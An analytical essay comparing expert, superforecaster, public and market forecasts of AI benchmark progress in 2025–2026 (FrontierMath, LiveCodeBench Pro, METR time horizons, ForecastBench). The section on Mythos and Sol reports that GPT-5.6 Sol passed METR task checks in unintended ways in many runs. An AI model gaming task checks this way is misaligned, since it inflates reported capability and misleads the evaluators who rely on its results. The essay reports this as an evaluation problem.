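Several panelists decline to answer questions they have inside information about, as one Hypermind contestant did with GPT-4's MMLU score. This is fair to the others, but it removes some of the forecasts most likely to be right. The experts' median may therefore be lower than if everyone reported what they knew.

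### Three percentiles and their penalties

For each benchmark score, panelists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A 75th percentile of 41% means the panelist thinks there is a 75% chance that the score will be below 41%. The 25th and 75th percentiles form a 50% interval, so about half of these intervals should contain the actual score. The AI 2025 survey used wider intervals, 80% of which should contain the score.

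The institute scores each number separately. For a percentile written as a fraction $\tau$, a forecast $q$ and a result $x$, the penalty is

$$L_\tau(q,x)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(x-q) & \text{if } x\ge q\\ (1-\tau)(q-x) & \text{if } x<q\end{cases}$$

For the 75th percentile, the penalty for a result one point above the forecast is three times the penalty for a result one point below it. This asymmetry gives forecasters an incentive to report their true estimates. If a forecaster raises $q$ by a point, she adds $1-\tau$ to her penalty when the result is lower than $q$ and subtracts $\tau$ when it is higher. These effects balance on average when the chance of a lower result is $\tau$, which is the definition of the percentile she was asked for.

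The argument assumes that a panelist's prize money falls in proportion to her penalty. The institute acknowledges that large prizes for the top few can tempt people to report forecasts more extreme than their actual beliefs.

The three numbers also make it possible to separate two kinds of uncertainty, the doubt within each expert's mind and the disagreement between experts. The institute fits a smooth distribution to each person's percentiles, pools the distributions, and splits the variance of the pool:

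$$\text{total variance}=\text{average of individual variances}+\text{variance of individual means}$$

Across all questions of this kind, about half of the total uncertainty comes from disagreement among the experts, and about half from each expert's uncertainty about their own forecast. A median of 75% therefore doesn't show how much the experts disagreed or how unsure each of them was.

### FrontierMath

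In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, the institute asked panelists to forecast the best score on Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath at the end of three different years. Panelists saw a starting score of 19%, which Epoch AI had measured for OpenAI's o4-mini in April.

| End of | Experts | Public | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 27% | 40.7% |
| 2027 | 55% | 38% | open |
| 2030 | 75% | 50% | open |

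The institute says that superforecasters predicted much the same as experts.

For 2025, the experts' median was 9.7 points too low and the public's was 13.7 points too low. Measured from 19%, the gain ratios are 1.8 and 2.7. The experts' ranges were much better than their central forecasts suggest. The medians of their 25th and 75th percentiles were 23.3% and 41.3%, so someone who gave those numbers would have had the result just inside her interval. Her three penalties would be

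$$0.25\times 17.4+0.5\times 9.7+0.25\times 0.6\approx 9.4$$

The public's corresponding numbers were 20%, 27% and 35%, which put the result outside the interval and bring the total penalty to 16.3.

Half a year earlier, respondents to the AI 2025 survey had forecast 40% for the same date, which was almost exactly right. They started from a score of about 24%, based on OpenAI's own report for o3, and the median respondent expected a rise of 16 points. LEAP's experts started from Epoch AI's figure of 19% and expected a rise of 12 points. The lower starting score accounts for about 5 of the 9 points between the two forecasts. The LEAP experts also had less time left for scores to rise.

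The experts' forecast looked very accurate until late in the year. When the institute published its paper on 10 November, the best score was 29%, two percentage points below the experts' median forecast. The best score then rose by almost 12 points before the end of the year.

Panelists who expected low scores and those who expected high ones often both assumed that benchmark scores follow an S-curve. One optimist wrote that gains would speed up as scores approached 50%. Some pessimists thought the fastest progress was over and the curve had begun to flatten. On the simplest S-curve, scores rise fastest halfway to the ceiling, so if the fastest progress was already over at 19%, the ceiling had to be below 38%. The record passed 38% within months.

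Skeptics also questioned whether companies cared enough about mathematics, whether enough good training data existed, and whether language models could do advanced mathematics at all. One mathematician called the models "linguistic pattern-replication machines". Optimists pointed out that a computer can check most mathematical answers, which makes it easy to reward a model for being right. They also noted that scores had risen quickly on older tests such as MATH and GPQA.

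In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on a corrected version of the test, in which Epoch AI had repaired or removed 128 faulty problems. The experts had expected 75% by the end of 2030, and the public had expected only 50%. The corrected version has 285 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, so the standard error of such a score is about 2 points, and luck can't explain the 12-point margin over the experts' forecast. Some models from earlier in 2026 might also have scored above 75% if Epoch AI had corrected the problems sooner.

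The 87% may not count. Under the question's rules, if Epoch AI changes the problems, the institute is to commission a test on the April 2025 version. If that is impossible, the institute decides the answer with at least three outside specialists. To reach 75% on the old version, even a system that solved every sound problem would have to match the answer key on 53 of the 128 faulty ones.

GPT-5.2 gives a rough idea of what Fable 5 would score on the old version. It scored 40.7% there and about 67% on the corrected one. If the same proportion held for Fable 5, its 87% would become

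$$87\times\frac{40.7}{67}\approx 53\%$$

which is slightly below the experts' forecast for the end of 2027. So the rules could make a forecast of 75% for 2030 look too optimistic, although AI has already done better than that on sound problems. The institute wrote the rule to protect forecasters from a change in difficulty, and could not have known how many answer keys were wrong. As evidence about whether the panel underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, I think the corrected test is clearly the better guide.

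### LiveCodeBench Pro and its 15 hard problems

The fourth wave ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025 and included a question on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark whose problems change every quarter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the experts' median forecasts for the best score were 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, results showed that GPT-5.2 had scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

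A reader objected in the comments that this score rests on very few problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 in the set. At the time of the survey, the four best models had solved one each, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore raised the number of problems solved by at least one model from three to five, a smaller advance than the jump from one to five suggests.

Each of the 15 problems is worth 6.7 points. The experts' forecasts amount to two solved problems for 2026, one more than the best models had solved, and five for 2030. The standard error of GPT-5.2's score is about 12 points, so its success rate on a large collection of similar problems could easily be 20% or 45%.

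The way the question resolves makes high answers more likely still. It asks for the best score, and the institute says the result will be at least 33% even if later sets prove harder. A lucky result therefore stays on the record. Suppose that a model's true success rate is 14%, exactly the experts' forecast, and that its successes on different problems are independent. The chance that it solves at least five of 15 is

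$$\sum_{k=5}^{15}\binom{15}{k}(0.14)^k(0.86)^{15-k}\approx 0.05$$

If ten such models each attempt one set, or one model attempts ten different sets, the chance that at least one score reaches 33% rises to about 39%. The record could therefore reach the experts' 2030 forecast even if no model is as good as they expected the best one to be that year.

However, if GPT-5.2 had been no better than its predecessors, with a true success rate of one in 15, it would have solved five or more problems only about 0.2% of the time. That figure is somewhat too low, because people noticed GPT-5.2's score only after it had come out high, but a real improvement is still a much more likely explanation than luck.

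GPT-5.2 solved all three problems that the four earlier models had solved between them, and two more, which is a large gain for someone who wants a program that works. The reader's comparison with the earlier models' combined total also understates that gain. As with the pooled runs on FrontierMath, nobody could have used the four models to solve all three problems without some way of telling which answers were right.

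The objection does weaken the institute's broader conclusion. A single result on 15 problems shows that the 2026 forecast was too low, but not how much the experts had misjudged AI programming. The experts could also have done better, since OpenAI released GPT-5.2 nine days before the survey closed, and the rule that only the best score counts was a reason to forecast higher. Some panelists did expect much more, with a quarter of the superforecasters putting the 2030 score at 60% or above.

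### METR's 80% time horizon

For the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute chose a measure with no maximum score, METR's 80% time horizon. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits a curve to a model's success rates on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks of different lengths, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%.

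According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the longest 80% horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

That was already more than the public's forecast. The experts expected

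$$\log_2\frac{3.4}{1.5}\approx 1.18$$

doublings over the 255 days from the start of the survey to the end of the year, or one every seven months or so. The Mythos result amounts to 1.05 doublings, almost nine-tenths of the forecast growth, after 18 days. For the experts' median to be right, the record can rise by only another 10% in the remaining months. If it kept doubling at the rate the experts expected, it would reach about 6.6 hours.

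This leap came partly from the timing of METR's tests. The 1.5 hours was the best result METR had published, which could lag behind the ability of the best existing model. Anthropic had announced Mythos on 7 April, with a score on SWE-bench Verified 13 points above that of its previous best model. That was two weeks before the survey opened, so panelists had reason to think that 1.5 hours was probably out of date. Some may have doubted that METR would measure a model that Anthropic was keeping from the public, but the forecasts suggest that many simply extrapolated from the 1.5 hours.

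The panel also forecast when a model would first reach an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The experts' median forecast was 2030, the superforecasters' 2028 and the public's 2037.

The experts' two answers imply a sharp slowdown. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 hours takes 1.23 doublings, which would take three to four years if the 8-hour mark were reached in 2030. Each doubling would then take 29 to 39 months, compared with seven months in 2026. The superforecasters' answers imply a much milder slowdown, with each doubling taking 10 to 20 months. The medians for the two questions may come from different people, so these figures need not match what any one panelist believed. Experts may have had specific reasons to expect trouble with longer tasks, or they may have based their 2026 answers on recent scores and their 2030 answers on a general sense that eight hours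 is a long time.

### ForecastBench

In the fourth benchmark, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, AI systems assign probabilities to events that have not yet happened, so they cannot have memorised the answers. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark uses market questions from sites such as Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket, and dataset questions that a program generates from economic, financial and other databases. The institute compares the systems with superforecasters who answered a set of questions in 2024.

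In October 2025 the superforecasters were still clearly ahead of the best language models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, where lower is better. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. The institute extrapolated that trend and expected models to match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

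In the fifth wave, which the institute published on 23 February 2026, panelists forecast when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In its summary, the institute called the superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the summary omitted a passage from the full report about what such a victory would mean. Many panelists had written that AI does well on questions with plenty of data, such as weather or share prices, and badly on geopolitical questions, where data is sparse. Superforecasters were among those who argued most explicitly that the benchmark's design favoured an early AI win. Their scores dated from 2024, and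 new AI systems answered different questions, so the two could be compared only through a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute also tested new systems every two weeks, so one might eventually come out ahead by chance.

The complaint about the word "bullish" is reasonable, since someone can expect AI to win a contest soon and think little of the contest. But the summary was less one-sided than Good Judgment suggests. The sentence before the disputed one, which Good Judgment quotes, mentions debate about the achievement's significance. The objections also do not undermine the forecast of 2028. If superforecasters thought the rules made an AI win easier, an early date was the right answer. They knew the benchmark's weaknesses better than most of the experts did, which may be why they named an earlier year.

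Good Judgment also has a commercial interest in the answer. It pointed out that superforecasters still led the overall table and that, on market questions, the nearest AI system's error was almost one and a half times theirs. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* added that few questions had resolved, and that most of those were short-term or came from datasets.

By July, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from the superforecasters, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first model to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters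 on dataset questions in May.

A "statistically indistinguishable" result is consistent with equal accuracy but doesn't establish it. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that, if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 14% of the time. The fewer questions have resolved, the harder it is to detect a real difference. The best of many systems has also probably had some luck. The institute claimed only parity, and it warned that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable as time passes. It planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in the autumn of 2026.

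*The copier line*, an independent reanalysis of the market questions, found that forecasters can do fairly well on them by copying the current market price, which they can see. On the institute's scale, where constant answers of 50% score 50 points and perfect foresight scores 100, copying the price would score 70.9. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points more than that and Cassi 5.7 more. Of 527 forecasters in the table, 442 did worse than the price they had seen.

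If all 527 were exactly as good as the market, about 26 would still pass a test at the 5% level by luck. In the reanalysis, none demonstrably beat the price after a correction for this. Cassi and the superforecasters do pass without the correction, which is fair evidence because other people had singled them out beforehand. Cassi's advantage over the price in adjusted Brier score is 0.022 and the superforecasters' is 0.017, but the confidence interval around each is about 0.034 wide, so it is hard to tell which is better. Their scores may be similar partly because both stayed close to the market.

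If parity counts as the milestone, the superforecasters' date was about two years too late, the experts' about four and the public's about seven. If AI has to win outright under the question's rules, the superforecasters' date of 2028 could still be right. The experts' date of 2030 is harder to justify, because it fell outside the institute's published interval, which ended in January 2028.

### When the same people answer again

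The institute planned to repeat some questions once a year, and first did so in the eighth wave. In the repeated question, panelists forecast how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale with credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The question was not about benchmarks or dates for human-level AI, although the institute wrote in the title of its summary that panelists had updated their AI timelines.

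Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts', which halved the gap between the two groups. A one-off survey in 2026 would have shown the two groups nearly in agreement, but not that the superforecasters had moved toward the experts' view.

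Repeating the question also reveals changes in individual forecasts that partly cancel out in the averages. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both waves, nine months apart, 15% raised their forecast by more than a level and 11% lowered it by more than a level. Some may have been responding to events, and others may have forgotten their first answer.

These changes come from comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones. The published figures for the whole panel are less suitable for measuring change. In 2025 the experts gave a 63% chance that AI would be at least as important as electricity, and in 2026 they gave 70%. Part of that rise may reflect who answered, since some experts had dropped out and others may have joined. The number completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves alone.

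Comparing benchmark forecasts from different waves is harder still. Experts forecast a score of 75% on FrontierMath for 2030 and, a few months later, 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro for the same year. The tests differ in difficulty, so the lower figure doesn't mean the experts had become more pessimistic. If the institute repeats the FrontierMath question with the corrected problems, the median will probably rise even among people whose view of AI has not changed. Published scores on ForecastBench also shift. *The copier line* notes that the superforecasters' score on the 100-point scale fell by 4.7 points in four months, although they had made no new forecasts, because the institute's reference point for the scale had moved.

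The institute also hopes to identify its most accurate panelists and look at their longer-run forecasts. With only one or two results, this would mostly pick out the optimists. The FrontierMath score for 2025 was higher than the central forecasts of at least three-quarters of the experts, so nearly all of the best forecasts came from the most optimistic quarter. Those people probably expect faster progress on everything else too, whether or not they are right. A useful selection also needs questions on which optimistic forecasts turn out too high. The public sample offers a small check, since the institute already knew how accurate many of the people in it had been in earlier studies. The more accurate ones did not consistently expect more or less progress, and no correlation between past accuracy and expected progress was stronger than 0.27.

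### Experts and superforecasters

The institute's first report on the panel found that when experts and superforecasters disagreed, the experts tended to expect more progress. The AI benchmark questions do not fit this pattern well. The table gives the medians for the three benchmark questions with published figures for both groups, and also includes a first-wave question about driverless cars.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
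|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| First 80% success on eight-hour tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |

Superforecasters expected the least progress of any group on driverless cars and the most on the three benchmark questions. One explanation is that they treat benchmarks and real-world adoption as different kinds of problem. AI benchmark scores have historically improved fast, while driverless cars have repeatedly missed deadlines, so a forecaster who starts from base rates will expect fast progress on benchmarks and slow progress on driverless cars. In 2022, superforecasters do not seem to have given much weight to the history of fast benchmark improvement. By 2026 they had seen four more years of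 it, and their own forecasts for MATH and MMLU had turned out too low.

The order of the surveys could also explain it. The institute asked about driverless cars in the first wave and about the three benchmark measures in the fifth and eighth. Between the first wave and the eighth, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact by about twice as much as experts did. Superforecasters also spend twice as long as experts on each survey and write longer explanations, so they may have noticed more of the recent news.

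These results don't show that superforecasters are now better judges of AI than the experts. On FrontierMath, the two groups forecast almost the same scores, and both were too low. On ForecastBench, the superforecasters came closer, but the subject was forecasting, their own profession. The two groups' forecasts for the METR horizon at the end of 2026 differ by only six minutes, too little for the result to show which group forecasts better. The date of the first 80% success on eight-hour tasks will be a better test, because the groups' median forecasts are two years apart.

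## Forecasts for the end of 2026

As of 4 December, the forecasts for 31 December 2026 look too low on FrontierMath Tier 4 and probably too low on METR's 50% time horizon. In May, traders on Manifold expected a best Tier 4 score of about 68%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September, though on a corrected version of the test. Most forecasts of the time horizon made around the turn of the year were between 20 and 24 hours, but METR had too few long tasks to tell whether the best models had reached that range.

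### The AI 2026 survey and its markets

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project closed their second yearly survey of AI forecasts on 25 January 2026. The AI Futures Project had found it useful to write down forecasts for 2025 and compare them with what happened, and wanted to do it again. Its questions cover benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue, public opinion and "uplift", which usually means how much AI speeds up people's work.

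The organisers do not seem to have published the median forecasts or the number of respondents yet. The closest substitute is a set of Manifold markets that copy the survey's questions and rules, including one on the best Tier 4 score and one on how fast METR's time horizon doubles. Some people probably took part in both, since one trader reminded the others to fill in the survey before it closed. But the markets are a poor substitute, because they reflect the bets of a few dozen people using play money. The surviving prices also date from February to May, when traders had seen models released after the survey closed.

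### Tier 4 from 18.8% to 97.6%

In December 2025 the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score was 18.8%, or 9 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reported in January that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of the 48 (31%), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in the spring. The table shows the probabilities that traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* gave to possible scores before and after GPT-5.4 Pro's result.

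| Best score in 2026 | 23 February, 24 traders | 9 May, 33 traders |
|---|---|---|
| below 50% | 16% | 12% |
| 50% to 60% | 23% | 15% |
| 60% to 70% | 26% | 30% |
| 70% to 80% | 22% | 27% |
| 80% to 90% | 9% | 12% |
| 90% or more | 4% | 4% |

The implied median rose from about 64% to about 68%. The probability of 90% or more did not change. One trader thought he had probably already raised his estimates too much.

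In June, Epoch AI replaced the test with its corrected version. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 88% on the new version and GPT-5.5 about 75%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which is consistent with solving 40 of the 41 private problems. It then solved the one problem that no AI system had solved before, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

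If Astra's score counts, the gain ratio for the February median is

$$\frac{97.6-18.8}{64-18.8}\approx 1.7$$

and for the May median it is 1.6. But the starting score comes from the old version and the result from the new one, so both ratios are too high.

Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 original problems and removed 7, which leaves 31 that were sound from the start. A system that solved all 31 and earned nothing on the others would have scored 62% on the original test. In May, traders put 73% of their probability on scores of 60% or more, most of it above 62%. Epoch AI did not disclose the extent of the errors until two days after the date of those prices.

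Suppose Astra had taken the original test, solved 97.6% of the sound problems and matched the answer key on a fifth of the faulty ones, as the luckier models did on Humanity's Last Exam. It would have scored

$$\frac{0.976\times 31+0.2\times 19}{50}\approx 68\%$$

which is the May median. The match is a coincidence, and it does the traders little credit. Someone who forecast 68% without knowing about the errors was expecting a model that fails about a third of research-level problems, and Astra fails almost none that have a correct answer key.

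### Whether the corrected score counts

Astra's score probably counts under the "comparable difficulty" clause in Manifold's rules. Of the 43 problems in the new version, 31 are unchanged, and the other 12 should now require the mathematics their writers intended. If the new version did not count, the answer would have to be the best score reported on the old one. That could be as low as GPT-5.4 Pro's 38%, in which case most traders would have been far too optimistic, even though AI solved the whole test that year.

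A trader who bet on a low range could reasonably object to counting the new version, because models score higher on it without being any better at mathematics. In 2025, Eli Lifland did not count the harder Tier 4 towards the original FrontierMath question, and fairness is also a reason not to count a test that got easier. But the 2026 rules, unlike those for the 2025 question, said in advance that updates could count. Lifland will again make the final decision.

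He also has to check that the system cost no more than people would. For o3 in 2025 he had guessed a few costs and drawn a line between them, but the new rules on Manifold lay down a procedure. The resolver estimates what it would cost people to solve each of the $n$ problems and sorts the costs from $c_1$, the cheapest, to $c_n$. If the AI system solves $k$ problems, it may spend up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}c_i+(n-k)\,c_k$$

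Suppose a test has four problems that would cost $1,000, $2,000, $5,000 and $20,000 to have mathematicians solve. A system that solves the $2,000 and $5,000 problems may spend $7,000, and one that solves all four may spend $28,000. The limit rises fastest near the top of the scale, so a system with a nearly perfect score like Astra's may spend almost as much as mathematicians would cost for the entire set. The cost rule is therefore unlikely to exclude Astra's score.

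Lifland can also adjust or disqualify scores if there is evidence that a model trained on the problems. OpenAI has the solutions to some of the Tier 4 problems, so someone might argue that Astra trained on them. If Astra's score were disqualified, the best score would be Fable 5's 88%, since Anthropic doesn't have access to the solutions. That score is also well above the market's median.

In another market, Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, the creator uses the top score on Epoch AI's leaderboard, so traders did not have to consider comparable difficulty. On 16 June they put the chance of a Tier 4 score of 80% or more at 98.9%. Five weeks earlier, traders in the survey's market had put it at 16%.

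So far, the forecasts appear to have been too low, probably by about 30 points. A ruling against using the corrected version would reverse that conclusion. New models can hardly change the result, since the score can rise by only another 2.4 points. Epoch AI's *AI in math* listed no third version of Tier 4 in late November. Its newest mathematics benchmark, from September, consists of 68 problems that were still unsolved in August.

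### Forecasts of the 50% time horizon

On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra forecast on Planned Obsolescence that the longest 50% time horizon reported by the end of 2026 would be 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at 4 hours 49 minutes, so she expected about 2.3 doublings. Extending the trend since 2019, a little under two doublings a year, would have given somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because the recent pace might have been faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40 hours, which she thought METR would be unable to measure in practice.

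| Forecaster | Date | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR staff, 10 to 12 people | apparently late 2025 | 68% above 16 hours, 29% above 32 hours |
| Cotra | 14 January 2026 | median 24 hours |
| Manifold, 30 traders | 1 February 2026 | median about 20 hours |
| Cotra | 5 March 2026 | above 100 hours |
| Manifold, another market | 19 April 2026 | 89% above 20 hours |
| Manifold, another market | 16 June 2026 | 96% above 20 hours |

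The staff figures come from an informal poll that someone posted in the comments on Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*. Interpolating between the two probabilities gives a staff median of about 22 hours. The best published result when they answered seems to have been 2 hours 42 minutes, so they expected about three doublings. They all assumed that METR would still be reporting a similar measure. They put the chance that the question would have a clear answer at only about 60%, because METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours, and this warning has held up better than any other forecast in the table.

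Cotra abandoned her January forecast after seven weeks. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's tests that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that agents were unlikely to still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months. She guessed that their time horizon would by then exceed 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

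### Why the test ran out

METR has to see a model fail in order to find its horizon, the point where the fitted curve crosses 50%. In a simple version of that curve, a model with horizon $h$ succeeds on tasks of length $t$ with probability

$$p=\frac{h}{h+t}\qquad\text{so}\qquad h=t\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose the ten longest tasks each take a person 16 hours. A model that solves five of them has a horizon of 16 hours. If it solves eight, the horizon is 64 hours, and if it solves nine, 144 hours, so one more task more than doubles the estimate. If it solves all ten, the formula gives no finite estimate. METR also uses results from shorter tasks, which makes the fitted curve more stable, but when a model solves nearly all of those, the results add little information about where the curve falls to 50%.

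The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of about 12, or 3.6 doublings. Its lower end was barely above Opus 4.5's result, and its upper end above every threshold in Manifold's February market. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real, and quoted METR's David Rein, who called the measurement "extremely noisy."

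METR can write longer tasks, but timing a 100-hour task means paying a skilled person for two and a half working weeks, and one person's time is an unreliable baseline. METR already relied on estimated human times more often for its long tasks than for its short ones.

Cotra also doubts that very long tasks are a distinct kind of task. Several programmers can't usefully split the debugging of one failed test, but a team can divide a month-long project into parts. If AI agents could divide work this way, a system that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any length, making its time horizon unlimited. She expects this to work only partly, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months.

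Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

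This matters for forecasts that continue the past trend, because models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4 (4 minutes, in March 2023) and o1 (40 minutes, in December 2024). The doubling time then fell from about six months before o1 to about four months between o1 and Opus 4.5. If the flat stretch had produced the fast growth, growth should have slowed after o1.

### Mythos, Sol and the question of cheating

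In May, METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* placed this at the upper edge of METR's range, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had then. The 80% horizon in the same update exceeded most of the Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecast.

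The lower bound passes Manifold's thresholds up to 14 hours, but it doesn't strictly show that the horizon is above 16 hours. It also doesn't show whether Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was too high or too low.

In June, METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours, when METR counted cheating runs as failures, to more than 270 hours, when it counted them as successes. In a cheating run, the model passes a task's checks in a way that the task's designers did not intend. METR does not regard the figures as robust.

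Cheating in about half of the runs on 16-hour tasks would be enough to produce a gap this wide. On the simple curve above, a horizon of 11.3 hours corresponds to a success rate of 41% on those tasks, and a horizon of 270 hours corresponds to 94%.

Counting a cheating run as a failure makes sense for anyone who wants the work done, but it also assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which the run didn't test. The low figure therefore probably understates what Sol can do. What it did in these runs was certainly worse than the high figure suggests.

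How accurate the forecasts were depends on which figure is used. The high figure is at least 11 times Cotra's forecast of 24 hours and above every threshold in Manifold's February market. If the low figure is used, Sol did worse than Opus 4.6, Mythos has the record at "at least 16" hours, and 24 hours could still prove too high. The forecasts of 20 to 24 hours were probably too low, though no reliable measurement confirms this yet. Mythos was already at the limit of what the test could measure in the spring, and stronger models have come out since.

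### The doubling-time question

The survey's own question about METR asks for a doubling time, which avoids relying on a single noisy value. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* explains the method. Only models that set a record when they came out are included. For each new record, the organisers take all the records from the preceding 12 months, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the date, and calculate

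$$\text{doubling time}=\frac{\ln 2}{\text{slope}}$$

The fitted doubling time therefore depends on when the record rises during the year, as well as on its starting and ending values. If the record goes from 5 hours to 10 after six months and to 20 after twelve, the doubling time is 6 months. If it goes from 5 hours to only 6 after nine months and then to 20 after twelve, the fitted doubling time is 7.4 months. One trader noted that a revision of METR's tests had raised the late-2025 figures, which makes growth in 2026 look slower.

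On 8 March, the median implied by 63 traders' positions was about 3.9 months, with an 18% chance of less than three months and a 5% chance of more than seven. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer raise their spending on reinforcement learning so quickly.

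This question can have an answer even if METR stops measuring. A trader calculated that if METR published nothing after Opus 4.6, the result would be 3.7 months, based on the seven records in the year before that model's release. The formula would then give a precise answer to a question about 2026 based almost entirely on models from 2025. The result also depends on which estimate is used for Sol. At 11.3 hours, Sol is not a record and drops out of the calculation, but at 270 hours it adds four doublings to Mythos's 16 hours within a few months.

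### What METR's November update could change

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's newest evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks estimated to take humans far longer, as well as tasks that are more open-ended. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker where success depends on judgement. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

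These are the long tasks that the forecasts needed, so the year-end answer may well depend on them. For the doubling-time question, the survey's rules allow a new set of tasks only if it is a "clear successor" in which tasks of the same length are about as hard as before. Longer coding tasks could meet that condition, but open-ended tasks might not, because a model that can do an eight-hour programming task may fail at an eight-hour experiment-design task. Lifland could reasonably accept only part of the new set.

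He may also count models that come out in 2026 but are tested after New Year. *AI #196*, a newsletter from late November, mentions OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 and Google's Gemini Neon as recent releases, and a January measurement of any of them could still change the result. The question on the longest horizon has a stricter deadline, since only what METR has measured by the end of 2026 counts.

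*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's figures greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. If that is right, the forecasters may have underestimated METR's figures without underestimating how useful AI is in research.

### Cotra's ten tasks

In January, Cotra also made forecasts that don't depend on a benchmark's scale. In each of five areas, she named one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and a harder one she gave about a 20% chance. She reviewed these forecasts as of 13 August in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

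| Area | 80% task | Status | 20% task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a typical ten-year-old | done | Slay the Spire 2, at a top player's level | not done |
| Logistics | organise a child's birthday party | unclear | organise a wedding for 100 guests | far off |
| Video | coherent four-minute film | close | ten-minute film of festival type | not done, possible |
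| Making games | two-hour visual novel of low quality | probably done | excellent ten-hour text adventure | not done |
| Mathematics | hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | done | paper fit for a top journal | ambiguous |

She concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of successes alone is weaker evidence for this. Her probabilities imply about five successes by December, so at an even pace about three would have been due by August, 60% of the way through the forecast period. She counted three, or four with the ambiguous paper. Her estimate therefore rests partly on how close the unfinished tasks seemed to completion. She also had two AI models do much of the scoring, and she notes that easily specified tasks tend to be easier for AI.

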